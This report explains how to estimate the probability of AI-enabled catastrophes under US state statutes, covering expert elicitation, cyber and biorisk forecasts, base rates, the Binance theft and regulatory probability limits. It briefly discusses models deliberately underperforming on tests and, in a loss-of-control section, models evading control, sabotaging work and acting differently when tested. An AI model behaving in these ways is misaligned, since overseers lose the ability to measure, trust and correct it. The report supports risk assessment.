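In a real assessment, all five numbers behind the rate of 0.012 would be uncertain. If each of the three steps could be three times more or less likely than estimated, the rate could be up to 27 times higher or lower, and the yearly probability would be between 0.04% and 28%. If N and q could also be wrong by a factor of three, the range would be 0.005% to 95%.

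Those extremes assume that every error goes in the same direction, but independent errors partly cancel. If each of the five inputs has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three of its estimate, the rate has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of about 12 of its own estimate (3 to the power of √5, if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The yearly probability then ranges from 0.1% to 13%. Its average over all possible values is about 3%, well above the central estimate of 1.2%, because tripling an input adds more risk than dividing it by three removes. A developer that multiplies five best guesses and reports the product will therefore tend to understate the risk.

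Independence is often a poor assumption. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if testers fail to get a model's best performance, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on the tests will be too low. They expect the probability of this shared error to matter more than any other input.

These errors affect comparisons less than absolute figures. The invented model doubles the risk whether there are ten attackers a year or a thousand, provided it doesn't affect their number. A developer might therefore have decent evidence that a safeguard reduces the risk from 2 times the baseline to 1.2 times, but almost none about whether the baseline is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. This makes SB 53 hard for a company to apply, because whether a risk is "material" presumably depends on its size as well as how much it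 has changed.

### Total risk and added risk

The total rate in the example is 0.012, of which the model adds 0.006. This addition is the marginal risk, which Newsom's working group advised legislators to focus on. It is more useful for judging whether releasing the model makes things worse, while an official planning for emergencies would want the total.

The statutory wording fits neither exactly. A catastrophic risk is one to which the developer's work "will materially contribute", so an attack in which nobody used the model does not count, however deadly it is. An attack in which the model gave expert help probably does count, even if the attacker might have succeeded alone. If all ten attackers use the model, every qualifying incident involves it. The numbers separate when only five do:

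| Yearly rate | All ten attackers use the model | Five attackers use it |
|---|---|---|
| All qualifying incidents | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Incidents in which the model helped | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Incidents that would not have happened without it | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The rate of incidents in which the model helped is the closest match to the act's text. A developer could still argue for the lowest row, because the act does not make clear whether help counts when the attacker would have succeeded without it.

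The lowest row also depends on what other companies have released. If a rival has already released an equally helpful model, a new release may add almost nothing to the total, although attackers can now use either. The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to measure. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as attackers make AI part of their ordinary work. Estimates of how much a model adds may then have to come from trials with recruited participants.

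### Why average harm is the wrong measure

Many risk models estimate expected harm, the average damage or number of deaths in a year. An attack that kills ten people at a rate of 0.1 a year averages one death a year, as does one that kills 10,000 at a rate of 0.0001 a year. Only the larger attack crosses the threshold, and its yearly probability is about 0.01%.

Averages also combine incidents that the statute treats separately. A model that made it easier to steal small sums from thousands of companies could greatly increase expected losses without changing the probability of an incident above the threshold.

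Expected harm is hard to estimate for catastrophes because it can depend mostly on the very worst events. In the invented example, 30% of successful attacks exceed 50 casualties. If attacks ten times as large are ten times as rare, 3% exceed 500 and 0.3% exceed 5,000. Each tenfold step then adds the same amount to the average number of casualties. The average therefore keeps growing as the analyst includes larger attacks, while the chance that a successful attack exceeds 50 casualties stays at 30%.

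An analyst cannot calculate the probability of an incident above the threshold from an average alone. The analyst needs the number of successful attacks and the spread of their sizes, which several published models combine before reporting a result.

### SaferAI's six-step method

Murray and his co-authors work mainly at SaferAI, the organisation that scored companies' safety frameworks. Their method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, break each into a chain of events, estimate the risk without AI, select test results relevant to the chain, ask experts how AI would change each estimate, and combine the answers.

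How much of the danger the result covers depends on which scenarios are chosen. Murray and colleagues define a scenario by an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and their categories allow 560 combinations for cyberattacks. They keep those that are realistic, have precedents or seem likely to change with AI. This favours familiar attacks over new ones, which they think is acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months.

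The chain has the same structure as the invented example, except that it splits N into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. This separates two effects of AI, which can draw in new attackers and can also let existing ones work faster. Where an attacker must complete several steps, analysts multiply the probabilities. Where either of two independent routes will do, the chance of success is

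P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

so routes with chances of 30% and 20% give 44% together. More detailed chains make each question easier to answer, but they cost more and can leave out routes that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for.

Analysts set the baseline using crime statistics, incident reports and expert review. In one check, the researchers changed three of the twelve probabilities in a model, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The result is useful, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with unusually good records.

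Experts then connect the chain to evaluation results. The researchers show them a benchmark task and ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if this were the hardest task its AI could solve more than nine times out of ten. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating the benchmark score to the probability of one link in the chain. A developer could in principle run the benchmark before release and read the probability off the curve, though the curve would still be expert opinion.

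The experts answer using a version of the Delphi method, a structured survey in rounds. Each gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their reasons as a group and then revise their answers privately. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values from the ranges, runs each set through the chain and records the results. All the values in a set come from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about several links has those estimates used together.

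The method does not quite give the statutory quantity, which is the chance that a single incident exceeds the threshold. Its last step is meant to give the yearly probability of at least one successful attack, along with the average harm. The paper also describes claims about the chance that a whole year's cyber damage exceeds a given amount. To get the chance for a single incident, an analyst would have to model the distribution of damage per attack separately and take q from it. Murray and colleagues recommend separate models for extreme events because their own estimates describe uncertainty about the average and probably understate the risk when rare attacks cause most of the damage.

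### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. The paper uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking tactics, for the links.

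The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A full set of answers required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, one for every combination of ten inputs and five levels of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, five invented professional profiles and asking it the same kind of question in each role. One human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

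In the models, the best AI available in October 2025 increased expected yearly losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. At that time, the leading systems solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% in BountyBench, the study's two benchmarks. The estimated losses were even higher for an AI that could solve every task. That higher estimate is probably the better guide to AI models in late 2026, because they can take over well-designed test networks by themselves.

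Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead attackers and slow them down, but the fall is partly due to a flaw in the simulation. The experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. If the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a small chance of 100, its average is above 10, and replacing it with a range from 8 to 12 lowers the average even though the best guess stays the same.

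The main cause of the increases varied by scenario. In some it was more attackers, and in others it was a higher chance of success or more damage per attack. It was never the number of attempts per attacker. Relying on capability evaluations alone is therefore a problem for a developer, because they mostly inform estimates of the chance of success.

In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from an attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so an estimator who put the attackers, the attempts and the damage each 70% lower would get a total 37 times smaller. The human experts did estimate larger increases in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten.

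Neither the human experts nor the simulated ones have been shown to give accurate estimates. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have been less sure of them, but the correlation between distance and stated uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI, although they were told it could do everything the weaker one could. Eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts, who tended to give lower estimates than the human experts, so Murray and colleagues think the totals may be systematically too low. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

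A developer preparing a release would also have to account for safeguards in these risk models. The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to an AI's abilities, because determined people could still get around the protections in place at the time. It suggests multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker obtains such access. The safeguard tests that companies already commission could reasonably be used to estimate that chance, if they could produce a probability and not just a count of failed attempts.

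Some researchers prefer to model costs. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose 2025 framework Murray and colleagues describe, drew on more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They looked for steps that take at least 10% of an attack's resources and measured how much AI cut the cost of each. Costs are easier to observe than probabilities, and a fall in costs helps explain why more people might attack. But to calculate the chance of a billion-dollar incident, researchers would still need to estimate how attackers would respond to lower costs.

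### Borrowing from the nuclear industry

Engineers have used chains of probabilities to estimate the risk of rare disasters since at least 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. The study used fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system. It combined the probabilities of previously observed failures to estimate the chance of an accident that had not yet happened.

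The approach transfers badly to AI in one respect. Engineers have a list of a reactor's pumps and valves and records of how often they fail, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model because users can apply it to tasks that its developer never considered.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, a 2025 paper by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, tries to make up for the lack of a parts list for AI systems. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work through a catalogue of a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths between these features and possible harms in both directions, and record their assumptions. Starting from a catalogue makes assessors less likely to consider only widely discussed attacks, though SaferAI's researchers think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

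The assessors choose a band of likelihood that spans orders of magnitude, rather than a single probability, and combine it with a level of severity. Bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are too coarse for some of a developer's decisions. If each band covers a factor of ten, doubling or halving the risk will leave it in the same band about 70% of the time, so the assessment would usually not show the effect of a safeguard that halved the risk. The bands are suited to a first estimate of whether a risk is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

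### Writing the scenario before estimating it

All of these calculations leave out attacks that nobody has imagined. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose to keep moving events from the third group into the second. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and where someone could have stopped it. A separate group of insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, estimates its likelihood and cost. A third party combines the estimates, publishes them and commissions the next scenario.

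The most useful part of the design is that underwriters judge the likelihood of stories they did not write. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, and its author has a reason to defend it. Underwriters who did not write the story are freer to conclude that the event will almost never happen. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that underwriters can panic too, and an inflated estimate might then lead a regulator to delay or ban a technology without good reason.

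The paper gives a formula for what an analyst misses by not speculating. If the analyst would have noticed an imagined risk anyway with probability π, the error in expected yearly loss is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

where λ is the yearly rate of the event and ξ is its average loss. The statutory question needs q in place of ξ. For a scenario that would produce a qualifying incident at a rate of 0.004 a year, an analyst with a one in four chance of noticing it would underestimate the rate by 0.003 on average. That is half the entire baseline in the invented example.

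This result depends on the underwriters' estimates being about right on average, which nobody can check for events that have not occurred. The proposal's main precedent is a US terrorism insurance programme in which insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. This precedent is weaker than it looks because the insurers do not estimate how likely the attacks are, and for AI, probability is harder to estimate than losses.

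Detailed scenarios also make rates harder to estimate. The Atlanta scenario specifies a street corner, a date and an hour, which helps an insurer count the insured buildings nearby, but the chance of that exact event is close to zero. To get a useful rate, the underwriters would have to estimate the chance of any similar attack in any city, and someone would have to check that no two scenarios counted the same attacks. The rates of distinct scenarios can be added, so 0.012 and 0.003 make 0.015. The sum still covers only the scenarios the writers thought of. Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude that many scenario-based models may give only a lower bound on the total risk.

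### Adversaries who adapt

Attackers, unlike valves, adapt to safeguards. In the invented example, the safeguard lowers the rate from 0.012 to 0.0072, assuming the attackers it stops go back to working without AI. They might instead switch to a downloadable model that is almost as helpful. If all ten attackers switched and each had a 0.35% chance of success with that model, the rate would fall only to 0.0105. The public would be hardly any safer, even though the developer's model would no longer contribute to the risk.

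The number of attackers also depends on their chance of success. If doubling that chance leads twice as many people to try, the rate rises fourfold, to 0.024. SaferAI asks experts to estimate both numbers, but its models do not link them. Its cyber models also leave out how defenders might respond, because SaferAI thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster. If defenders use AI to repair weaknesses quickly, the estimates will be too high.

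A chain with five inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and a chain with ten inputs has 45. Analysts can include only the connections they consider important by using a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events depend on one another. Some researchers who co-wrote the workshop paper have proposed using one to represent attackers and defences together. But an event that depends on ten others, each of which either happens or does not, may need 1,024 separate probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, in which a defence changes the attack and the new attack changes the defence. Simulations of many interacting attackers and defenders can include such loops, but they need still more assumptions about how each side behaves.

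When data are scarce, a more elaborate model can be less reliable than a simple one. Participants in the workshop favoured building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. If all the models rank one safeguard above another, a developer can have some confidence in the ranking even when the models' absolute estimates differ. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share a source of error, as they would if they all used the same language model as an expert. Jackson and colleagues also warn that this use of a language model is circular, since it would be used to help estimate the dangers of systems much like itself.

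### Loss of control

The calculation works least well when the model itself is the attacker. Analysts can estimate the risk of fraud and sabotage starting from past cases, because criminals committed both before AI existed. An AI system evading its developer's control has no such precedent, so the baseline is zero and the total risk equals the added risk. Analysts have to estimate that risk without past cases, which are their main source of evidence.

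It is also unclear what to count as an attempt. N could be the number of conversations, the number of long tasks or the number of copies running at once. Whatever the unit, the attempts are not independent, because copies of one model share the same training. If a rare situation leads one copy to sabotage its work, thousands of others in the same situation may do the same. The Poisson formula would then misstate the chance of a catastrophe even if the average rate were correct.

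Developers cannot easily estimate p from tests either. If a model never tried to evade control in 10,000 tests, its developer could be 95% confident that the chance of an attempt was below about 0.03% per run. That would still allow for up to about 300 attempts in a million similar runs after release. The estimate assumes that the model behaves the same way when it can tell it is being tested, and the developer may not know whether it does.

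Behaviour tests and real incidents provide some evidence that models sometimes act against instructions. An analyst would then have to estimate how likely it is that the model keeps going when someone intervenes, that it gains access to something dangerous, and that more than 50 casualties follow. Experts can give probabilities for these later steps, but they have little to base them on because there are no comparable cases.

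### Checking a risk model

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophes can't be checked against records of past events, as flood estimates can, and waiting for enough catastrophes to test them would defeat the aim of assessing the risk before release. Jackson and colleagues suggest varying each input to see which ones change the estimate most, and recording every assumption with the evidence that would overturn it. They also suggest reviewing the estimate when a new AI model or kind of attack appears, without waiting for a fixed date. These checks can expose a fragile estimate, but an estimate that passes them can still be wrong.

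Analysts can learn more by testing one link in their risk model against an experiment. Before using the results of an uplift trial as an input, they can write down what the model predicts and check whether the results match. When researchers pooled the tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, the results were consistent with AI multiplying the success rate on a typical task by anything from 0.74 to 2.62. That range would have ruled out a risk model that predicted a fivefold increase, but not one that predicted a doubling or one that predicted no effect.

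## Forecasts, past disasters and the shortage of data

A developer that distrusts a long chain of estimates can instead ask well-informed people for the final probability, or count how often similar disasters have happened. Experts have estimated the risk of AI-enabled epidemics, for which there are almost no past cases to count. There is better data on billion-dollar damage because cyber thefts of more than $1 billion have happened, but people carried out those thefts, and AI's part in them is hard to establish.

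### What experts predicted about epidemics

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming language models had gained certain abilities, and with various safeguards in place.

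| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Models gain several stated abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders as well | 0.4% |

On these figures, the abilities add 1.2 percentage points to the estimated risk, and the two safeguards together remove 1.1. An AI company controls only one of those safeguards, so it could not attribute the whole reduction to its own filters.

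The question's toll of 100,000 deaths is also 2,000 times the statutes' casualty figure of 50, so the chance of passing the lower figure must be higher. How much higher depends on how common smaller outbreaks are. If outbreaks a tenth of the size were ten times as common, a yearly rate of 0.3% at 100,000 deaths would imply about six human-caused outbreaks with more than 50 deaths every year, which is plainly wrong. If they were only twice as common, the same 0.3% would imply a rate of about 3% a year for outbreaks with more than 50 deaths. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, in which a chatbot might play no part.

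These forecasts are also hard to apply because they are conditional, while the statutes concern what a model would contribute to. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains the difference with an election. A forecaster might expect a bad economy if the opposition wins, but only because a bad economy would make it win. Similarly, a world in which chatbots match virologists probably also has better software for designing proteins, and perhaps better vaccines. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% includes the effects of whatever else the experts imagined in that world, so it doesn't isolate the harm that language models would cause, let alone the harm from one company's model.

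Most of the participants thought that models would match the virologists only after 2030, but tests with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then put the risk closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%. But the experts may have assumed that a model with that score would be a great help in a real laboratory, and Hong and colleagues found little support for that in their trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025.

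Active Site, the organisation behind that trial, told the institute about it in August 2025, and the institute asked forecasters to predict the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's report, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their forecasts also moved notably closer together, but this is weak evidence that the new forecasts are right, because participants had also seen one another's answers and some may simply have moved towards the group.

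The participants also linked uplift to risk. If a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful, they would expect the chance of an outbreak to double. Suppose that a share s of the risk comes from people whose success would rise fivefold, and that the rest stays the same. Then

(1 − s) + 5s = 2

and s is 0.25. On this simple reading, the forecasters believe that about a quarter of the risk depends on how well novices can do laboratory work. A developer could use their ratio to translate a trial result into a change in risk, which few other sources offer. But no outbreak data exist to test it, and the ratio is another conditional forecast. A fivefold result would also be a sign that AI had improved in other ways.

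### The record of AI forecasts

Most forecasters have repeatedly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

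Some of the misses were large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Alexander notes that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave this only a 5% chance of happening within the year. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The score reached 94% by September.

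This was an informal exercise, and Todd scored his own forecasts along with other people's. The misses are also less independent than they look, because one mistaken assumption can produce a dozen wrong forecasts. Todd traces many of his own misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often predicted something between the faster trend and the older one, and the faster trend continued.

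It is tempting to conclude that forecasts of catastrophe must be too low as well, but that follows only in part. A person can be wrong about when an ability will arrive and right about what it would lead to. The institute's figure of 1.5% already assumes the abilities, so a mistake about their date doesn't affect it. The mistake does matter for anyone who wants a single forecast for 2028. Suppose a forecaster gives the abilities a 10% chance of existing by then, and puts the risk at 1.5% with them and 0.3% without them. The overall forecast is

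0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%

If the abilities are in fact certain to exist, the same beliefs about harm imply 1.5%, more than three times as much.

Todd also finds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI's effects on the world lagged well behind its test scores, and harm might lag too, because an attacker with a capable AI assistant still needs materials and a way to avoid arrest. But the comparison may be weak, because GDP changes only when thousands of firms change how they work, while a catastrophe may need only one group.

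Reputation is a poor guide to which panel a developer should consult, because superforecasters were among the worst at predicting AI's abilities but the best at predicting the laboratory trial. A developer could also get an answer in minutes from AI forecasters, which, according to Alexander, now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, like everyone else.

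*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats an earlier forecasting tournament as the gold standard for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe, in the sense that it is the best source available and the alternatives are poor. In the tournament, 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group and then revised them. The paper notes that the two groups disagreed substantially and that their forecasts may be wrong.

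Nobody will learn soon whether the experts' figures were right. Ten years without such an epidemic would only slightly favour a yearly risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5%, because the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and still 86% at the higher.

### One question or many

SaferAI models cyber risk by asking a panel of experts dozens of narrow questions and multiplying the answers. Critics think experts would do better if they saw everything known about a new AI model and then estimated the yearly damage directly. They mainly object that a fixed set of questions can leave out something that would change the answer completely. Very profitable attacks will attract many more criminals, for instance, and companies that are losing a lot of money will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates only the final figure can allow for both without turning them into equations. The critics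 still want experts to explain their reasoning so that other people can examine it.

The modellers reply that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to think about. When asked about total damage, each expert may picture a different attack, so an apparent disagreement about risk may be about what the question meant. A standard textbook on eliciting probabilities also cites studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a quantity into parts gave better estimates, although the modellers accept that these studies are old and may not apply to cyberattacks. The modellers also want to know where the risk comes from, which a single total can't show, so that a company can see which safeguard would reduce it most.

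Another of the modellers' arguments, that experts agree more easily on narrow questions, is weaker, because agreement on each link in the chain can hide disagreement about the total risk. Suppose two experts accept every figure behind the previous section's invented rate of 0.012 incidents a year, but one also expects governments to respond to new models by tightening controls enough to stop nine attacks in ten. If an interviewer asks only about the links, the experts agree and the model gives a yearly probability of 1.2%. If the interviewer asks for the total, one expert says 1.2% and the other says 0.12%.

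Which method is more accurate depends on where most of the error lies. The chain should do better if experts are bad at combining many considerations in their heads, but asking them directly should do better if the chain's designer has missed an important consideration. The modellers concede that they don't know whether better answers still produce a better estimate once they are multiplied together. They would like to use both methods and check the chain for unrealistic parts against the direct estimates, but they have not yet done so because cybersecurity experts' time is expensive.

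The critics probably have the better case about the size of the risk from cyberattacks, where attackers and defenders react to each other quickly. The chain is more useful for choosing between safeguards. If a developer published both figures, readers could at least see how far apart they were.

### What an empty record proves

The historical record seems to offer firmer ground than opinion, but a short record without disasters proves very little. Suppose an event has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The highest value of p that is compatible with an empty record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

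(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for rates. If a kind of disaster has not happened in T years, the upper bound on its rate is about 3/T a year.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If there has been no attack in the four years since in which a chatbot helped someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, the upper bound on the rate of such attacks is 3/4, or 0.75 a year. At that rate, there would be a 53% chance of at least one attack in the next year. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would require 3/0.0001 = 30,000 years without an attack.

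Counting each company separately doesn't help much. Ten companies over four years make 40 company-years, which lowers the bound to 0.075. But these are hardly independent trials, because the companies' models improve together and an attacker can pick whichever is most useful.

The rule also assumes that the rate of disasters stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. The chatbots of 2023 were far less capable than those of 2026, so the absence of a disaster in 2023 is almost no evidence about the risk from a model released in 2026.

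The figure of 0.75 is only the highest rate that four years without a disaster cannot rule out. It is not a sensible estimate, and the true rate could be thousands of times lower. But a developer that reports a very low risk has to base it on test results, expert judgement or an argument about what attackers need, because the absence of past disasters cannot support it.

### Deaths and dollars

Attacks made without AI provide a longer record. Biological attacks by groups or individuals have been rare and mostly small. In 1984, members of a religious movement in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, 45 of whom went to hospital. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. If no such attack since 1984 has killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of 3/42, or about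 7% a year. The median expert's baseline of 0.3%, for a much larger disaster, is below that bound, but so is a figure ten times higher or a hundred times lower.

Chemical attacks have come closer to the threshold or passed it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 14 people and severely injuring about 50. That attack is above the outcome threshold only because the statutes count serious injuries. A few cases can be hard to classify because the result depends on how severe an injury must be to count.

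Large cyber losses are much easier to find. North Korean hackers stole $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance, a larger exchange, in late October 2026, according to FBI findings reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). Two thefts above $1 billion in the six years from 2021 to 2026 suggest a rate of about 0.33 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 1.2. The interval is wide because there are only two events, but its lower limit is above zero, unlike that for the biological record.

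Greig also reports smaller thefts of nearly $300 million from KelpDAO and more than $387 million from Bitget in 2026. An analyst can use cases like these to estimate how losses vary in size and what share of successful attacks causes losses above $1 billion. Estimating that share for biological attacks is almost impossible.

The average loss per attack is a poor substitute for that share. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, puts the average at $185 million in 2026, up from $50 million in 2021. It puts suspected North Korean thefts since 2021 at more than $13 billion. The thefts from Bybit and Binance account for over half of that total, and a forecast made in early 2025 from the previous four years of thefts would have included neither.

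Even this better record has gaps. Ransomware victims may not disclose what they paid, whereas anyone can see a large transfer on a public blockchain, so thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges are probably over-represented. Exchanges also hold billions of dollars that a thief can move in minutes. The rate for exchanges therefore can't simply be applied to hospitals or power companies, where an attacker would have to destroy $1 billion of property rather than transfer $1 billion of funds.

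### Whether the Binance theft would count

The Binance theft is a good test of the statutory definition because the loss was several times the threshold and the attackers used AI. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* (Landymore, 2026) summarises Binance's own account, which begins in June. An employee trying to install an AI coding tool clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of Homebrew, a program engineers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the relevant credentials, but the hackers had learned who worked on its wallet team.

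In September, someone posing as a project director offered another engineer a job interview. The engineer downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code that gave the hackers control of the computer. On 20 October they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers, according to security executive Ori Segal in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. The hackers took the money about nine days later.

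| Condition in the statutes | Does the theft meet it? |
|---|---|
| More than $1 billion of property lost or damaged | Yes, even if Binance recovers all of the roughly $3 billion that has been frozen |
| A single incident | Very probably, since months of preparation led to one theft |
| A frontier model materially contributed | Arguable |
| The model acted in one of the three listed ways | Probably not, because people directed the attack |

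Segal thinks AI's role in the attack was narrow. Apart from the internal tool, he says, "None of it required a model." His company sells a product for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in fake interviews, but the published sequence of events supports his view. The launderers then moved the funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

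If the internal tool gave the hackers a route to a computer they needed, its contribution was more than trivial, which may satisfy the causal test that courts would probably borrow. A developer would argue that the hackers benefited from the tool's access to Binance's systems, not its intelligence. A simple script with the same permissions might have served them just as well. The acts also apply only if the model that ran the tool was above the computing threshold.

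A test of hacking skill before release would not have revealed this danger, because the danger came from the permissions a customer gave the tool and from an intruder's ability to use them. A developer can test whether its model obeys an intruder's commands, but it can't know in advance what every customer will connect the model to.

It is also doubtful that the theft depended on AI. The same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, had stolen $1.4 billion from Bybit the year before, so it could already pass the billion-dollar threshold. Investigators may never settle the question, because the attackers destroyed tools and traces as they went, according to Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng. The amount stolen was public within a day or so. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October put it at about $6.3 billion, while the company was still investigating how the attackers had got in.

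Counting or excluding this one case greatly changes the estimated rate. If the theft counts as an AI-assisted incident above $1 billion, and is the only one since ChatGPT's release, the record is one event in four years, which gives a central estimate of 0.25 a year and a 95% confidence interval from 0.006 to 1.4. If it doesn't count, there were no such incidents, and the rule of three gives a range of zero to 0.75 a year.

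The statutes would very likely exclude this incident, whatever the tool contributed, because people chose the target, conducted the interview and directed the intrusion, so the model acted with meaningful human oversight. A hijacked tool that follows an intruder's commands also has not evaded human control in the ordinary sense.

The same condition excludes most of the past losses that make the damage figure look easier to work with. Past thefts can help an analyst estimate how often a successful intrusion costs more than $1 billion, but people planned and ran them. The closest precedent for a model carrying out such an attack by itself is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which is a precedent for the intrusion but not for the size of the loss.

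## The missing probability bar

A probability bar is a stated likelihood above which a risk counts as unacceptable or triggers a duty. The California, New York and Illinois acts don't set one, but regulators of nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries have used them for decades. One British limit applies to a single accident that kills 50 or more people, which is almost the same event that SB 53 covers.

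### Limits in other fields

| Field | What regulators count | Unit | Limit or benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Severe damage to a reactor's core | Reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| US aviation | Each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing | Flight-hour | 1 in 1 billion |
| British industry, risk to one person | Death of a member of the public | Year | Above 1 in 10,000 intolerable; below 1 in 1 million broadly acceptable |
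| British industry, large accidents | 50 or more deaths in one accident | Year | Above 1 in 5,000 intolerable |
| US workplaces | A worker's death from exposure to a substance | Working life of 45 years | 1 in 1,000 treated as significant |

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission derived the nuclear figure from ordinary death rates. In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, it decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. That risk was roughly 1 in 2,000 a year for the average American, so a reactor could add about 1 in 2 million. Because so small a risk is impossible to observe directly, the commission adopted a benchmark for an earlier event, severe core damage, whose probability analysts can estimate from records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail.

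They can also compare the benchmark with experience. There have been at least five severe core accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This doesn't prove that American plants miss the benchmark, because most of the world's reactors are outside the commission's jurisdiction, but it is a rough check on whether such estimates are believable.

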